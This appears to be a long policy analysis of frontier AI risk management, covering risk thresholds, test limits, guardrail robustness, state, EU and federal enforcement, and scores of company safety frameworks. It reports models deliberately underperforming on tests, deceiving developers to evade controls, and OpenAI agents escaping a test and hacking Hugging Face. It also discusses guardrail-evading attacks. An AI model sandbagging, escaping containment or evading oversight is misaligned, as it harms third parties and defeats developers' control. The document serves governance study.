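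*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a problem with multiplying probability by severity. The severity of human extinction appears to be infinite, so if a model has even a negligible chance of causing it, the risk appears infinite too. No safeguard could then make the model acceptable. Aviation avoids this problem by defining a class of catastrophic failure and limiting how often it may happen, instead of multiplying. An AI developer could do the same for extinction, though it would still have to estimate the probability.

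Risk estimates may become usable first for cyberattacks, which are common enough to leave records. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out how to move from descriptions of risk to measurable probabilities using Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one event depends on others. Other researchers have built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating each step with and without AI. The theft of an AI system's weights for use in a biological attack is much harder to model.

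Companies have adopted the easier half of Koessler and colleagues' proposal by publishing capability thresholds, but they mostly haven't published the level of tolerable risk that would justify them. Companies shouldn't set that level alone, because most of the people an attack would harm are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set it, as they do in aviation.

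Ziosi and colleagues' *Open Problems* discusses two gaps that would remain even if companies set a good limit for each risk. Companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. They also tend to consider each risk separately when deciding what to accept. If a model posed five independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 4.9%. A company that tolerated 1% for each risk might not tolerate 4.9% overall, but its framework probably wouldn't require it to calculate the combined risk.

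### What a passed test leaves out

In 2025 a harsher critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it in their own names, not for MIRI as a whole. They examined five frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described any process for estimating probabilities.

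They object most strongly to how companies interpret tests. A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a user may later find a better way to bring out its abilities, and a model may deliberately underperform. Companies tend to treat a low score as an upper bound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in five has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the ability, and the test misses 20 of them. The 800 harmless models also pass, so 20 of the 820 models that pass, or 2.4%, are dangerous. That risk may or may not be acceptable, but a company that writes "the model is below the threshold" has treated it as zero.

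Collman and colleagues also distinguish between listing risks and estimating the total risk. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those they can't detect. Their example of the last is persuasion. Anthropic's policy at the time left persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the ability well enough. But the same policy required a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, and a lack of understanding of persuasion can't support that case.

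Collman and colleagues want each company to publish and explain its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the residual risk it will accept. A number for unknown risks may be a guess, but they argue that the company is already acting on a guess, and that others can criticise it only if it is published. The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold supports their argument. METR could show how close Anthropic was to its limit because both the limit and the underlying figures were numbers.

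Some of the critique is dated. It covers OpenAI's first framework, which the company has since replaced, and it predates Anthropic's risk reports. Collman and colleagues also expect that honest estimates would show the risk to be unacceptable, largely because they believe superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Their point about tests doesn't depend on that belief, since a developer that expects AI to go well still needs to know how often its tests miss something.

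### NIST's proof and how long an approval lasts

Safeguards can also fail after a company has tested them and accepted the residual risk. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, about guardrails, the filters, rules and monitoring that are meant to stop a model from giving forbidden help. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It runs as follows:

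1. Take any checker, meaning a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer, for instance by putting a harmless question about the weather in front.
3. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
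4. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
5. This program would be short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
6. A program much shorter than n would then output the prompt, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just verified. So the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

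Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which limit prompt length.

The proof doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a filter doesn't need to verify it to block a prompt. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, but it would also make the system useless. To establish the conclusion, a proof would have to show that any filter that lets ordinary requests through also lets some attacks through. And if prompts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, even though nobody could compile it.

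The practical case for Vassilev's conclusion is stronger than the proof. People can express the same harmful request in countless ways, and many requests are ambiguous. In Vassilev's example, a request to show how people break the encryption banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Results so far also suggest that attackers will keep succeeding. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

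NIST concludes that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This would replace "one and done" security, in which they approve a set of guardrails and then leave it alone. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The refund shop's daily limit is an example of limiting damage.

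A capability threshold prompts a new decision about whether the risk is acceptable when a model becomes more capable, but the risk from an unchanged model can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a way past its filters. Suppose that happens once a month and the developer takes two days to repair the filter each time. The model is then open to misuse for 24 days a year. If repairs take two hours, the total is one day. An assessment made on the day of release would miss this difference, although the time to repair could be a good control indicator. Monitoring and review under ISO/IEC 23894 would allow for such a measure, but the organisation has to choose it and set the longest acceptable repair time.

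A developer can't update the safeguards on model weights that have been stolen or openly released. It gets only one chance to decide on an open release, so it has to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

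## Enforceability: what happens to a company that does not comply

A developer that releases a model before its promised safeguards are ready may face anything from bad publicity to a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The outcome depends first on whether a certificate, a contract or a law refers to the promise. The table starts with the weakest consequences.

| Instrument | Who checks | What happens after a breach | Who can change the text |
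|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own promise | The company, and outsiders as far as it lets them | Criticism, and possibly a lawsuit for misleading people | The company |
| Guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894 or NIST's framework | Nobody, unless the organisation asks someone to | Nothing | The body that wrote it |
| A certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company corrects the failure or loses the certificate | The standards bodies, though the company writes its own risk criteria |
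| A contract or procurement term | The customer | Compensation, or the end of the contract | Both parties together |
| A law | A regulator or attorney general, then the courts | Fines and court orders | The legislature |

The order is only approximate. If a bank buys AI only from certified suppliers, a supplier that loses its certificate could lose a $20 million contract, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one breach of its own safety framework.

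Customers can also make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into their contracts. Dhiman notes that US agencies and their purchasing rules increasingly treat NIST's voluntary framework as an expected baseline. But a contract that tells a supplier to "follow the NIST framework" is too general to enforce. The shop with the refund agent would do better to require a specific test, such as 60 new prompt injections every quarter, none of which may succeed, and the right to see the results.

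### California makes a company's framework binding

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) legally requires some developers to publish their own framework and comply with it. The law applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The first is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not specify which standards to use or how much of them to adopt. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement by explaining that it uses NIST's four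 functions for governance and its own method for everything else.

A developer can break the law in four ways:

- It doesn't publish or send in a document that the law requires.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.
- It doesn't report a critical safety incident, usually within 15 days of discovering it.
- It doesn't comply with its own framework.

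Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would take in that much in about ten minutes. Delaying an important model by even a day would cost more than the fine, so the law probably deters companies more through embarrassment and the threat of repeated violations than through the money.

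The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises a filter and then runs a model for 30 days without one. A court might count a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or one per day, with a maximum of $30 million. It might also count one for every customer who used the model, which would make the maximum far larger.

It is also unclear which version of a framework binds a company that has just changed it. A developer may modify its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it finds on 1 March that it can't meet a rule, it could drop the rule on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and tell the public at the end of the month. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied on 3 March, but the statute has no such provision.

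The law has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception covers only statements. A company that honestly but wrongly announces that it followed its framework may avoid a penalty for the announcement but still owe one for failing to follow the framework.

### A dispute about one ambiguous sentence

The hardest question is what a company's framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the "High" level for cyberattack. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

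OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had set out a narrower reading of when the safeguards apply. OpenAI was therefore interpreting its rule at the moment it had to apply it. If a court accepted any reasonable reading the company offered, ambiguity would protect the company. Courts often read unclear contract terms against the party that wrote them, but nobody knows whether a California court would treat a safety framework that way.

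In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale internal use.

### Incidents that California's law leaves out

OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53 because the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The threshold is high because the law focuses on "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For most smaller incidents, a developer has to report only if somebody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens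 outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The gap is especially odd for model weights. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights, but must report a theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe as the law defines it. A state agency might therefore learn about stolen weights only after someone had used them, too late to warn anyone.

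Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that does other kinds of damage.

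The case for starting with a narrow law is that governments know too little to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that legislating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because they have much of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check.

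Checking compliance is the weaker part of enforcement so far. SB 53 creates no inspectors. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The attorney general may learn more from employees. A developer may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation, and a worker who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

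### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them with California's. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act moved much closer to California's SB 53 before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office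 in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the original ban, a court could have found a release unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own protocol exactly. The current act gives New York a supervisor and earlier information than California gets, but less power over releases than the original ban would have.

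Colorado tried to reward companies for following outside standards. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those on jobs or loans. A company accused of breaking the law could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The law named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that could qualify.

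This gave a voluntary document legal value. A company could show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but nobody certifies compliance with NIST's framework, so a judge would have had to decide how many of its 72 subcategories a company must address and how thoroughly. This was never properly tested, because Colorado postponed the law to June 2026 and, Dhiman reports, repealed and replaced it that year. A company that had adopted NIST's framework mainly for the legal defence lost that benefit, even though the framework had not changed.

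### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has much larger fines. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on.

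These duties are broad, so the European Commission arranged for independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

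The safety and security chapter requires a framework, as SB 53 does, but specifies much more of what it must contain. Signatories have to define tiers of risk and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For security, they must state which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, so it may have to explain to the EU how it deals with them. Signatories also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about them, even if nobody has been hurt.

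The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is:

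3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

That is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, whereas the Commission fines it for breaking the Act, so a developer can't escape the Act's duties by rewriting its framework. A signatory that ignored part of the code would lose its easiest proof of compliance but could still argue that it had met those duties by other means.

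Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, will eventually play a role like the code's. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply, and a regulator who thinks otherwise has to show why.

On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, partly because the standards for these systems were not ready in time. The postponement is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Dhiman gives the new dates.

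| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A bank with a biased scoring system therefore has 16 more months before the Act's high-risk rules apply to it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The delay didn't affect the duties for frontier models. It shows that companies can gain time when the standards needed to apply a law are late, which gives those on standards committees a reason not to hurry. There is no evidence here that they stalled on purpose.

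### The US federal government has mostly asked

No federal law requires a US developer to have a safety framework. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a process for testing how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House had completed the testing framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government invites developers to take part but doesn't require them to.

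The framework is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model whose abilities exceed a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it.

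Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability might help hackers or let developers train for it. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer took part, whether its model passed or whether the threshold makes sense. The Federation proposes using research centres that the government already funds as independent assessors and leaving the final decision to cleared federal agencies. This would help catch errors, but a developer could still refuse to take part.

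The industry accord of 29 September 2026 couldn't create a federal fine either, because only Congress can authorise one. Congress might instead reduce existing penalties. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state and local laws specifically about AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. If Congress passed it as drafted, SB 53 would probably lose much of its force, and the effect on developers would depend on how demanding the federal framework was.

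SB 53 already gives way to federal rules in several places. It doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency could, in principle, agree to contract terms that free a developer from part of the state law. California may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

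California's legislators are moving the other way. On 7 December 2026 they introduced several bills, including AB 1, which builds on SB 53, and SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both and thinks AB 1 brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research done by AI, set minimum spending on safety and make developers wait before using new models for such research. The week before, Anthropic had announced that it would voluntarily try a two-week wait of this kind. Under the bill, Anthropic couldn't drop the wait when it became inconvenient, and its competitors would have to wait too.

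### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Since the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, the suit tests what older laws can do. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. SB 53 leaves such remedies intact because its duties add to those under other laws.

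The first claim is that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company removed safeguards during tests, missed signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court agrees that the assurances were misleading, the ruling will mean that a company's voluntary promises were already enforceable, at least when the public could have relied on them.

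The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer or an internet connection. This is a broad use of the concept, and a court may hesitate to treat the danger of future attacks on unknown victims as a nuisance, even if it has no doubt that the July attack happened.

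The state wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. At that rate, 200 violations by both would cost as much as one maximum penalty under SB 53:

200 × 2 × $2,500 = $1 million

If the court counted a violation for each of a million users who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. The method of counting violations will therefore affect the total far more than the penalty for each one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more than a fine, and SB 53 does not let the attorney general seek such an order.

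OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports that OpenAI pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards since July. The first reply could help OpenAI, because if careful companies had the same trouble, it may have been no more negligent than they were. The reply could also hurt, because it suggests that OpenAI should have known the danger, and matching the rest of the industry does not prove that a company was careful.

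Other plaintiffs are trying the same law. In August, several states warned OpenAI of "decisive action" in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). In November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their executives have said about catastrophic risk. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Both suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproved.

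### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

A company that can be fined only for breaking its own framework has a reason to make its commitments too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack before release, then releases a model whose filters lasted 900 hours. Another promises "appropriate safeguards" and releases a model whose filters lasted 100 hours. The first developer has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that 100 hours was appropriate, even though its model is more dangerous.

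The lawsuits add to this pressure. Bonta is using OpenAI's assurances against it, and the non-profits are using the companies' warnings against them. A company that had said less about its test environments or how AI might go wrong would have given them less to quote.

It is hard to tell how much companies have responded to this incentive. METR's and SaferAI's comparisons show that many of their frameworks were vague before any law made them binding. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause, which could be a response to the incentive. But the reason Anthropic gave, competition from less careful developers, would have applied without SB 53. OpenAI may provide a better test, since Constantin says it was rewriting its safety rules after the July attack. If the new version still doesn't specify when the disputed safeguards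 apply, OpenAI will have kept an ambiguity it knows about and has already used in its defence.

The state may be able to reject vague text. SB 53 penalises a developer that doesn't publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that says almost nothing about one of the ten matters arguably isn't compliant. This argument would be weaker against a framework that discusses the matter at length but relies on words like "appropriate", because the law asks developers only to describe their approach. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make in applying the law.

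Developers also write for more than one reader. A signatory of the EU's code has to give the AI Office a framework with defined risk tiers, and showing California a vaguer one would be awkward. Business customers may want specifics too. This reply is fairly convincing for signatories, but Meta didn't sign, and a company can keep separate documents for separate governments, as OpenAI partly does with its two frameworks.

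A legislature could also set the minimum itself instead of relying on the company's text. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases would have done this, and so would a law that set a required number of hours for the filters. Companies would then gain nothing from vague promises, since their duty would be the same whatever they wrote. The drawback is that legislators would have to choose a standard they may not understand well, and a fixed number can be out of date within a year. Automated attackers like Anthropic's may already have made any limit set in hours of human effort obsolete.

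With fines of $1 million per violation, a large developer has little to fear from writing a clear framework, and it may gain more in trust than it risks in penalties. If California raised the maximum to the EU's level but still let each company write its own rules, a developer could be fined $1.5 billion for missing a number it chose itself, and it would probably stop publishing numbers. Higher fines would therefore need to come with minimum requirements for what the framework contains.

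## Scores, compliance and incidents: what is known about practice

Fines and lawsuits can change what companies do only if somebody can find out what they are doing. The evidence addresses three questions: what companies promise, whether they keep their promises, and whether the promised safeguards prevent harm. The answers can differ, since a developer that promises almost nothing can easily keep its word, and one that follows a demanding framework may still have an unforeseen accident. Researchers know most about the promises, because anyone can read them.

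### SaferAI's scores for the promises

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

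| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating them | Treating them | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
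| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row uses the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between this combined best and the median is widest in governance. G42's yearly external audits and OpenAI's advisory committee, for example, each scored 90%, and other companies could set up something similar without new research. In risk analysis, even the combined best is only 39%, probably because nobody has yet worked out how to do much of it for AI.

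Some items were weak almost everywhere:

- No company described a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All twelve scored 10% or less.
- No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreaks that may succeed.
- For safeguards against losing control of a model, the median was 6%.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. All twelve scored 0%.

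Seven of the twelve also scored 0% on internal audit, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires of every certified company. Amazon is one of the seven. It holds a certificate for four of its cloud services, but its frontier safety framework doesn't commit it to any internal audit of the severe risks.

Scores for the security of model weights ranged from 74% for Amazon to 0% for Naver and xAI. Amazon spent nearly three pages on the subject and named particular encryption standards. METR had counted xAI among the 11 companies with provisions on weight security, which is compatible with a score of 0% because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and did not describe them.

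### What these scores leave out

A company could triple its score by copying paragraphs from its competitors, without changing anything its engineers do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share such results. Scores can also be too low, because a company gets no credit for good practices it doesn't write down.

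The researchers also checked whether a framework includes a process, but not whether the process is good. A capability threshold earns points even if the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Some of the scoring is subjective, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" covers a subject. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

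The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice and many accidents to learn from, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that AI companies do 18% of what they reasonably could at this stage. The combined best score of 54% is a fairer target, because at least one company has already committed to each part of it.

The ranking is also out of date. Anthropic's first-place score of 34% was for version 2.2 of its policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause, so it does not apply to the current policy.

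Other scorers have reached different results because they counted different things. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they rewarded explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other scorers also considered safety research and published test results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a newer scoring of this broader kind, used a panel of experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law, and is one of the six Seoul signatories without a published framework.

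Anthropic's average score was 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Grades varied more between domains than between the leading companies. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, and the best for safety frameworks was a B-. For "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, the best grade was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

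The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A broad index can partly hide such a change, because a company that promises less may make up the lost points by publishing more. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

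### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The best study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the eight commitments that companies began making in July 2023. It turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied these to all 16 signatories. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

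The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, and the gap doesn't show that signing early made companies behave better.

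Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for insider risks.

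The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. The lower figure is the right one. Three companies met two indicators each, so Amazon and Google, the only others above zero, must have met one each:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 = 17%

An average of 22.9% would require 11 points in total, but five companies that each met at most two indicators could together have earned no more than 10.

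A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. The signatories had not promised to publish their security practices, and they have a good reason to keep some details from attackers. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose as much without making theft easier. This argument is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether a company has an insider programme, but less so for details of how the programme works.

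Some of the zeros may also reflect the choice of companies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights hardly applies to them. On watermarking, companies that make no audio or images got full marks because they had nothing to label. That helped raise the average to 92%, compared with 84% for the eight companies that do make such content. Part of the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring commitments therefore comes from how the researchers scored companies to which a promise didn't really apply.

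The results are also two years old. More than half of the frontier safety frameworks appeared in 2025, after the study's cut-off, and most of them at least mention model weights. A repeat of the study would probably give higher scores, but better documents would not prove that security in practice had improved.

### What evaluators inside a company can add

Outsiders can't check whether only authorized staff access the model weights, what tests of unreleased models found, or how often something nearly went wrong. Stelling and colleagues note that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company that documents little from a careless one with thorough documents.

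In September 2026, several companies said they would give outside evaluators access. Dario Amodei promised a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic to verify whether the company followed its safety commitments and to report incidents. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish all the relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

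OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and company | What they will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
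| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and the monitoring of models | METR sets priorities within the selected run; the monitoring part is a preliminary agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

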